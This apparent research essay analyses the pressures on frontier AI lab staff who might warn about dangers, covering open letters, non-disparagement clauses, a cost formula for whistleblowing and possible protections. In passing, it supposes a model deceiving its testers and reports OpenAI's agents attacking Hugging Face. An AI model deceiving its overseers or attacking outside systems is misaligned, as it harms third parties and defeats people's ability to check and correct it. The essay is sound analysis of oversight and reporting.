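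Former employees were more likely than current ones to sign the letter by name. Six of the eight former employees did so, compared with one of the five current employees, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The other four current employees all worked at OpenAI. The signatories wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", and this pattern is what one would expect if that were true. With only 13 signatories, however, it could be due to chance. If seven of them had been picked at random to be named, there would have been about a 9% chance of picking at most one current employee.

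Nanda signed the letter under his own name and was still at Google DeepMind two years later. His case is only mildly reassuring for the four signers at OpenAI, because the letter followed a scandal about OpenAI's contracts, not Google's.

### Pacing the Frontier

The next major letter attracted nearly 100 times as many signatories. It had 1,134 when it appeared on 28 July 2026, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and more joined over the following day. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has listed 1,171 employees, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

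The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need if they ever decided to slow automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, although many people thought they had. They did not accuse any company of wrongdoing or reveal confidential information.

The letter's wording was deliberately mild. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi argues that the organisers got about as much as they could into a letter that so many important people would still sign. They asked for preparation rather than action, avoided words such as "pause", and did not spell out the threat to human survival. Someone could sign it while believing that their own employer was doing nothing wrong. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought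 the letter was "still softpedaling" the danger.

Seventy-six signatories added personal comments, and some went further than the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wanted companies to coordinate to slow it down. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Christian Ryan of Anthropic wrote "as a foreign national", so at least one foreign employee was willing to comment under their own name. But it is unclear from the comment whether Ryan depends on a visa, and Anthropic was backing the letter.

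Even so, most employees did not sign. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, compared the number of first-day signatories from each company with its staff count on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind and related Google staff | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

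Nine out of ten Anthropic employees did not sign a letter that their chief executive signed. Fear of management can hardly explain that. Some presumably disagreed with the letter, many probably never saw it before it came out, and plenty of people never sign anything. Since even a letter without obvious risks attracts only a small minority, the 13 signatures on the 2024 letter are poor evidence that hundreds of others were too frightened to sign. OpenAI's staff letter of November 2023, which 97% of employees signed within days of Sam Altman's dismissal, was a rare exception.

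The differences between companies are consistent with signing being less risky when an employer approves. The share of employees who signed was highest at Anthropic, whose chief executive also signed, and lowest at Google, which thezvi does not list among the companies that endorsed the letter. But Anthropic also attracts people who were worried about AI before they joined, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff, so the ranking might have been the same without any endorsement.

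All 1,134 original signatories signed before the letter's public launch, although they may well have known that their bosses supported it. If many other employees had been waiting for official permission, signatures would probably have risen sharply once the endorsements were public. Only about 90 more people signed over the next day, an increase of 8%. This gives no sign of a large group held back by fear of the company's reaction, although one day is a short period and the organisers had presumably already approached most of the likely supporters.

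Employees can also learn from an open letter what their colleagues think. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, said he signed because he thought the statement helped to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. An employee who has seen hundreds of colleagues sign knows that worrying about the pace of AI will not make them an outcast, and may find it easier to raise a more pointed concern later.

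### Agreement with Coxon

Six weeks later, some current Anthropic employees made more pointed statements. After Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Stanciuc, he also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but still had no plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly heading towards one.

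This was riskier than signing *Pacing the Frontier*, because Hubinger was writing, a few months before his own employer's stock market listing, about its failure to solve the problem he was responsible for. That makes it hard to describe him as silenced.

But Hubinger had reason to expect a tolerant reaction. Anthropic's leaders had long talked openly about extinction, and several had signed the July letter. Amodei soon responded in much the same way. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes him as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and notes that he then published a plan to keep building. Hubinger is also senior, and other companies would presumably be glad to hire him.

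When a chief executive already admits that a danger is real, an employee's warning about it can be safer to give but less effective. The employee's agreement adds credibility, but it tells the public less than it would if the chief executive denied the danger, and it does not reveal a decision, a test result or a broken promise that anyone could act on.

### The DeepMind contracts

Google DeepMind staff in Britain have objected to a lifetime non-disparagement clause in their contracts. Two researchers resigned in October 2026 over the company's military work, which led colleagues to check their own contracts, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

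*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of Google employees joined an internal discussion about the clause, and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. They also petitioned managers to remove it. Google told The Washington Post that it had always encouraged open discussion of safety and did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. The company had begun to drop the clause from new contracts but had not changed the old ones.

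An anonymous employee thought that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". It might also have survived because nobody at Google had thought about it for years. Staff had to look the clause up, which suggests that few were thinking about it before October, and it could do little to intimidate people who did not know it was there. The clause may have deterred people for the first time once everybody was discussing it.

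Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from Google on 20 October, objected to the company's contract to supply cloud services to Israel. Google has said the contract is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military work. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that before resigning, Liguori tried to change the company from inside by writing to her team, asking to discuss the contract at a meeting, and posting news articles in internal channels. A senior manager refused the discussion, and she says some of her posts were deleted for using the word "genocide".

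Liguori had been prepared for Google to fire her, but thought that "being sued by Google is different". The threat of a lawsuit remains after someone has left the company, sold their shares and found another job. She criticised Google anyway, before an executive told UK staff in early November that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees.

The promise makes it safer for former employees to give their opinions, but they presumably still have a duty of confidentiality, as Kokotajlo did after refusing to sign at OpenAI. A former DeepMind employee could call the company's safety testing inadequate but might be unable to show anyone the tests.

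### General statements and specific disclosures

Hundreds of current employees have now publicly expressed concern about AI, so frontier companies have not silenced their staff entirely. But staff may be free to voice general concerns, with their managers' approval, and still be unable to speak about a particular danger that the company would prefer to hide.

| What staff did | How many took part | Subject | Management's response |
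|---|---|---|---|
| Right-to-warn letter, June 2024 | 13, including one named current employee | Company contracts and retaliation | OpenAI had already begun to withdraw its exit terms |
| Petition to Google's chief executive, April 2026 | Over 600 | A Pentagon contract | Google signed the contract |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,134 at launch | Tools for slowing AI in future | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
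| Agreement with Coxon, September 2026 | At least two current employees | The dangers of AI and Anthropic's lack of a plan | Its chief executive mostly agreed |
| DeepMind contract protest, November 2026 | Dozens | A ban on criticising Google | Google promised not to enforce it against former staff |

Management approval does not explain all of this. Breese reports that Liguori and over 600 colleagues petitioned Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, against the Pentagon contract, which the company plainly wanted. That is three times the number of Google signatories Trask counted on *Pacing the Frontier*. The petition may have drawn on a much larger part of the company, and petitioning a chief executive exposes employees less than signing a public website. Still, hundreds of people opposed a specific commercial decision, which is more than one would expect from the narrower claim.

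Acting in a group probably helped, because a company cannot easily punish 600 people. It also mattered that they could object to the company's decision on the contract without revealing anything secret they had seen in their work. An employee who discovers that a model has been deceiving its testers may be one of only three people who know, so if a newspaper reports it, a manager will quickly be able to identify the source.

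When specific information about the companies does reach the public, it usually comes from people who are anonymous or have already left. The DeepMind staff who described the internal discussion did not give their names, and Liguori told her story after resigning. Current employees have signed mainly broad statements about the future of AI.

Pressure on shares, careers and visas would produce that pattern, but so would ordinary respect for confidentiality. Many employees believe they should keep their company's secrets, and some safety information is dangerous to publish. All the letters also came before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, so they cannot show how freely its staff would sign one now.

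Cases where the facts are already public but management would dislike criticism help separate the effect of pressure on current employees from that of confidentiality. In one such case, after NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent broad subpoenas to Encode and six other nonprofits that had criticised it, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected on X. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* quotes him as beginning "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career" and then saying that "this doesn't seem great".

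Achiam held a senior post, and his criticism was gentle and disclosed nothing, but he still thought it might end his career. In July 2026 thezvi listed him among OpenAI's signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, as the company's former head of mission alignment. He had evidently not been driven out of OpenAI. He no longer held the same job, but his title could have changed for many reasons.

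## How the pressures add up, and which protections reach them

An employee who loses a job for giving a warning can lose unvested shares, the chance to sell vested ones, months of pay and the right to stay in the country, all within a few weeks. A simple formula puts these losses on one scale:

expected loss = p × (U + d·V + m·W/12 + R)

Here p is the chance that the warning leads to dismissal, and U and V are the values of the employee's unvested and vested equity. If the company delays the employee's share sales or bars the employee from selling, d is the fraction of V that the employee loses. The number of months the employee spends without work after dismissal is m, W is a year's pay, and R is the cost of relocating.

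### Three employees

Suppose three employees each earn $600,000 a year and think there is a 30% chance they would lose their job if they gave a warning. A is a citizen who can sell vested shares freely. B is a new hire who is on a work visa and has no vested shares yet. C works at a private company and expects that being excluded from its share sales would halve the value of C's vested shares.

| | A | B | C |
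|---|---|---|---|
| Unvested equity (U) | $1m | $4m | $2m |
| Vested equity (V) | Any amount | $0 | $6m |
| Share of vested equity lost (d) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Months without work (m) | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Cost of relocating (R) | $0 | $0.5m | $0 |
| Loss if dismissed | $1.15m | $4.8m | $5.15m |
| Expected loss | $0.345m | $1.44m | $1.545m |

B and C stand to lose over four times as much as A. In all three cases, most of the loss is equity and very little is lost pay.

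A generous job offer from a rival company could therefore help more than most legal protections. If the rival gave B a new equity grant worth $3 million for the same period of work, B would lose only $1 million of equity on net, and B's expected loss would fall to $0.54 million. But B can't rely on getting such an offer, because the warning might put other employers off.

Some evidence suggests that people report more when losing a job costs them less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that large increases in unemployment benefits, which partly replace lost pay, led employees to file more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with weak internal controls. But unemployment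 benefits are tiny compared with $4 million in shares, so the study is a poor guide to how strongly AI staff would respond.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a 30% chance of losing $4.8 million as no worse than a certain loss of $1.44 million, but most people fear extreme losses more than this implies. Suppose dismissal would reduce B's total wealth, counting unvested shares and expected pay, from $5.3 million to $0.5 million. If B cares equally about each doubling of wealth, a common assumption in economics, the risk is as bad as losing about $2.7 million for certain. If A has $20 million, the equivalent certain loss is $352,000, barely more than A's expected loss.

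The formula also leaves out loyalty to colleagues, legal costs and every punishment short of dismissal, such as being taken off an interesting project.

This estimate also leaves out the good a warning might do. If B thinks a warning has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives, it would save ten lives on average, at an expected cost to B of $144,000 per life. If the chance is one in a million, the expected cost is $1.44 billion per life. Employees' decisions may therefore depend as much on whether they believe anyone would act on a warning as on what they stand to lose.

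Measured values for some of these terms would be more useful than invented ones. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* (Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos) used data from lawsuits, a professional networking site and background checks to examine the careers, finances and social lives of up to 1,168 people who had accused companies of defrauding the government. A similar study of AI staff could estimate how long critics go without work.

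### Which protection helps whom

The next table shows each employee's expected loss if one protection worked perfectly and nothing else changed.

| Protection | Term it changes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $345,000 | $1,440,000 | $1,545,000 |
| Full pay between jobs | m | $300,000 | $1,350,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Unvested shares preserved | U | $45,000 | $240,000 | $945,000 |
| Equal access to share sales | d | $345,000 | $1,440,000 | $645,000 |
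| No need to relocate | R | $345,000 | $1,290,000 | $1,545,000 |
| Anonymity that halves the risk of dismissal | p | $172,500 | $720,000 | $772,500 |

Preserving unvested shares would help A and B most, while equal access to share sales would help C most. All of these protections would work less well in practice than assumed in the table.

### Reinstatement and back pay

Getting the job back could restore pay, vesting and visa sponsorship together. Several federal whistleblower laws offer reinstatement, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Congress has not passed, would extend it to AI staff. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, says the bill would also provide back pay, benefits, compensatory damages and lawyers' fees. It would double the back pay, partly to make up for the lack of punitive damages. For B, doubling six months' pay would bring in $0.6 million, an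 eighth of the loss. Reinstatement, or damages that covered the shares, would be worth much more.

Employees seldom win such cases outright. The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation complaints under 25 federal laws. Between fiscal years 2018 and 2023, it recorded outcomes for 803 complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report securities fraud. It found merit in nine and dismissed 466. Another 156 ended in settlements, 89 moved to federal court, and employees withdrew the rest.

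About a fifth of these employees therefore got something from the process. If B had a one-in-five chance of recovering all the lost shares and pay, but not the cost of relocating, the expected loss would fall only to about $1.18 million. This estimate is probably optimistic, because settlements rarely repay everything. But some of the 89 may have won in court, and a researcher with strong evidence and a good lawyer should do better than average.

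The process also takes much longer than the 60 days a dismissed visa holder generally has to find another sponsor. In its 2027 budget request, OSHA gives the average age of its open cases as 151 days in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 187 the year before. If cases arrived steadily and all took equally long, each would take about 300 days. Completed investigations took 279 days on average in 2020, according to the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights advocacy group.

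OSHA acknowledges that a large backlog could deter workers from reporting because they fear waiting too long for an investigation. Its whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025 while complaints rose, according to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. The Labor Department wants to move enforcement of all but one of the 25 whistleblower laws to a new Office of Civil Rights. That office would presumably handle AI cases too, though nobody yet knows whether it would investigate them faster.

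Wilson and colleagues want AI employees to be able to go to federal court if the department has not decided their case within 180 days. Employees could then stop waiting for the department, but they would have to pay for a lawsuit.

California's Labor Commissioner has had a longer backlog. CalMatters' *As More Californians Allege On-the-Job Violations, Labor Groups Say Bosses Retaliate* reports that 4,878 retaliation claims were awaiting investigation in April 2023, while the office decided 237 in all of 2021. An AI researcher would probably do better in court, where SB 53 lets a judge order temporary relief.

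A company has good reason to resist quick reinstatement. It may believe that the employee mishandled valuable secrets, and a temporary order could force it to give that person access to more of them before the facts are established. Paid leave would be a reasonable compromise, because salary and vesting could continue while the employee had no access to the company's systems.

### Protecting the shares

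No frontier AI company is known to promise that shares will keep vesting during a retaliation dispute. Such a promise would reduce U and avoid an argument about how to value lost shares. If B's shares are worth $4 million at dismissal and $12 million when a court rules three years later, damages based on the earlier price would cover only a third of their later value.

Employees who expect to be fired for poor work could file a baseless safety report to keep their shares vesting. If B's grant vests at $1 million a year, a two-year dispute would be worth $2 million to B. To prevent this, the company could place the shares with a third party, who would release them only if the employee won or settled. An honest employee would still need other money to live on during the dispute.

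A binding promise of equal access to share sales would reduce d. OpenAI has partly equalized access by giving current and former staff the same sales limit, though in its December 2024 sale it guaranteed former staff less if demand to sell was too high. Augment reports that more than 600 current and former employees took part in the company's October 2025 sale, and that about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. Former employees can therefore sell, but nobody has reported a contractual guarantee that critics can sell too.

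Such a guarantee would still let the company choose the buyers. Some sellers might pass the financial information they receive to a competitor, but OpenAI seems to have accepted that risk in June 2024, when it stopped excluding former employees who work for competitors from its share sales. A guarantee for critics would add little to that risk.

### Anonymous channels

An anonymous channel reduces p, and so reduces every loss in the formula. California requires large frontier developers to run one for covered employees, but outsiders cannot tell whether the channels work. AIWI's *AI Companies* finds that none of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral publishes results such as the number of reports or how many people left after making one. By contrast, 54% of the 70 Dutch firms in one study published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

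Even learning about an internal reporting channel can expose an employee. A former insider told AIWI that managers were automatically notified when someone took training on internal whistleblowing.

Companies may benefit from more internal reports. AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million such reports at over 1,000 listed American companies, which linked more reports to fewer and smaller government fines. This is only a correlation, and well-run companies might both encourage reports and break fewer rules.

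Anonymity can also shift some of the risk onto colleagues. Suppose three people know about a bad test result, and one of them would face a 30% risk of punishment for reporting it openly. If that person reports it anonymously, and a manager who wants to punish the source is equally likely to blame any of the three, each of them faces a 10% risk, including the two who didn't report it.

An anonymous accusation may also be hard for the company to check and for the accused person to answer. A system that lets investigators exchange messages with the source without learning their name would make both easier. It would not help much if the questions were so technical that answering them would identify the source.

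### Support funds and grace periods

Some nonprofits help with legal costs. AIWI lists funds that offer AI insiders free legal advice and grants, including one run by LASST. Each fund chooses its own cases and decides how much to give, so employees cannot be sure of help before they warn. It is unclear whether LASST's fund is still operating. A directory entry, Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, marked it inactive in April 2026, but AIWI's page still recommends it.

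Such grants might also cover some lost pay, but replacing B's unvested shares alone would cost $4 million. A company could portray an employee with outside funding as a paid campaigner, particularly if the donors want to slow AI development. A fund could partly counter this by publishing its donors' names and letting independent lawyers choose the cases.

Insurance would spread the cost more widely. If one employee in 100 gave a warning each year, and all had B's risk of dismissal and potential losses, the average cost would be $14,400 per employee per year. But people already thinking of warning would be the most eager to buy insurance, which would raise the price. No insurer is known to offer such a policy.

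A longer grace period for visa holders would reduce R by giving them more time to find a sponsor. The US government currently allows up to 60 days and has proposed abolishing the grace period. In the table, removing the need to relocate saves B only $150,000, but the real benefit is probably larger, because $500,000 may not make up for taking children out of school or for a partner giving up a job.

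Opponents can reasonably object that a longer period would help everyone who lost a job, including people dismissed for misconduct. But limiting it to whistleblowers would give any visa holder facing dismissal a reason to claim they had given a warning. Extra time for everyone seems better, because officials would not have to judge each warning before a family could stay.

### Rewards and false alarms

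A financial reward offsets the loss instead of reducing it. Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Program Results for FY2025* (2026) reports that the US securities regulator awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in the 2025 fiscal year, an average of at least $1.25 million each. That average is less than B's expected loss, and nobody can count on an award when deciding whether to report. If B had a 5% chance of receiving one, the award would have to be about $29 million for B to break even. The regulator would normally pay nothing for a report of a danger that breaks no law.

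*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found evidence against the usual objection that rewards attract false alarms. It studied the False Claims Act, which lets people sue companies that defraud the US government and keep part of the money recovered. After appeals court decisions increased the financial incentives, people filed more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share of them. If the extra money had mostly attracted worthless claims, that share should have fallen.

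This is good evidence about fraud, but AI dangers are harder to verify. Investigators can check whether an invoice is false, while experts might disagree for months about whether a model is deceiving its developers. If only one report in five identified a real problem and each cost $50,000 to check, finding a real problem would cost $250,000. That would be cheap if the danger were serious and the checks were confidential, since a false alarm in a newspaper could do much more damage.

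It is also unclear who would pay for the rewards. Fraud rewards come from the money the government recovers, but there may be nothing to recover if a warning prevents an accident. Paying a share of a later fine would reward an employee who let the problem grow. A fixed payment would avoid this if it went to employees whose early reports an independent panel found useful, though the panel would need access to the company's evidence.

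### The company's interest in secrecy

Protecting people who disclose information makes it harder for a company to keep secrets, including some that should be kept. A stolen training method could help a competitor or a hostile government. Wilson and colleagues argue that employees can often warn without revealing such secrets. The finding that a model is dangerous may not be a trade secret, even if the company's method of testing it is. If the evidence includes trade secrets, the employee can give it only to the authorities.

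This argument is mostly convincing, but even a bare finding can be sensitive in AI. If someone reports that a model can design a certain weapon, other developers learn that this is possible and roughly how capable a model they would need.

It is harder to say whether protections cover disclosures to private evaluators. In September 2026, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed AI companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Koch notes that two days later OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers it accused of mishandling sensitive information. Koch and two co-authors argue that under voluntary rules a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". They note that OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced it.

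An employer should be able to dismiss someone who gives away secrets, even to a well-meaning evaluator. But it should not be the only judge of whether that happened. An independent reviewer could examine the evidence without making the secrets public.

### Pressures that no current remedy reaches

Current remedies do little about blacklisting. Wilson and colleagues list a ban on punishing employees for using their whistleblower rights in a previous job as a typical protection, but rejected applicants could seldom prove that this was why they were turned down. Better protection could even make it harder for potential whistleblowers to get hired. De Mot (2024), in *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire*, argues that whistleblowing schemes can lead employers to choose applicants partly by how likely they are to blow the whistle. An AI company might then avoid hiring people with a record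 of safety activism, including many who have never reported anyone.

A longer grace period would not restore lost progress towards a green card. Reinstatement would help only if it came quickly enough for the original application to continue. An employer's promise also cannot protect a foreign researcher from a government that dislikes the warning.

These protections also cannot stop a warning from hurting friends on the same team, or change the mind of an employee who finds the company's safety plan convincing because they own a lot of its shares. An outside evaluator who owns no shares may be more likely to notice what such an employee has missed, but only if the company gives the evaluator access.
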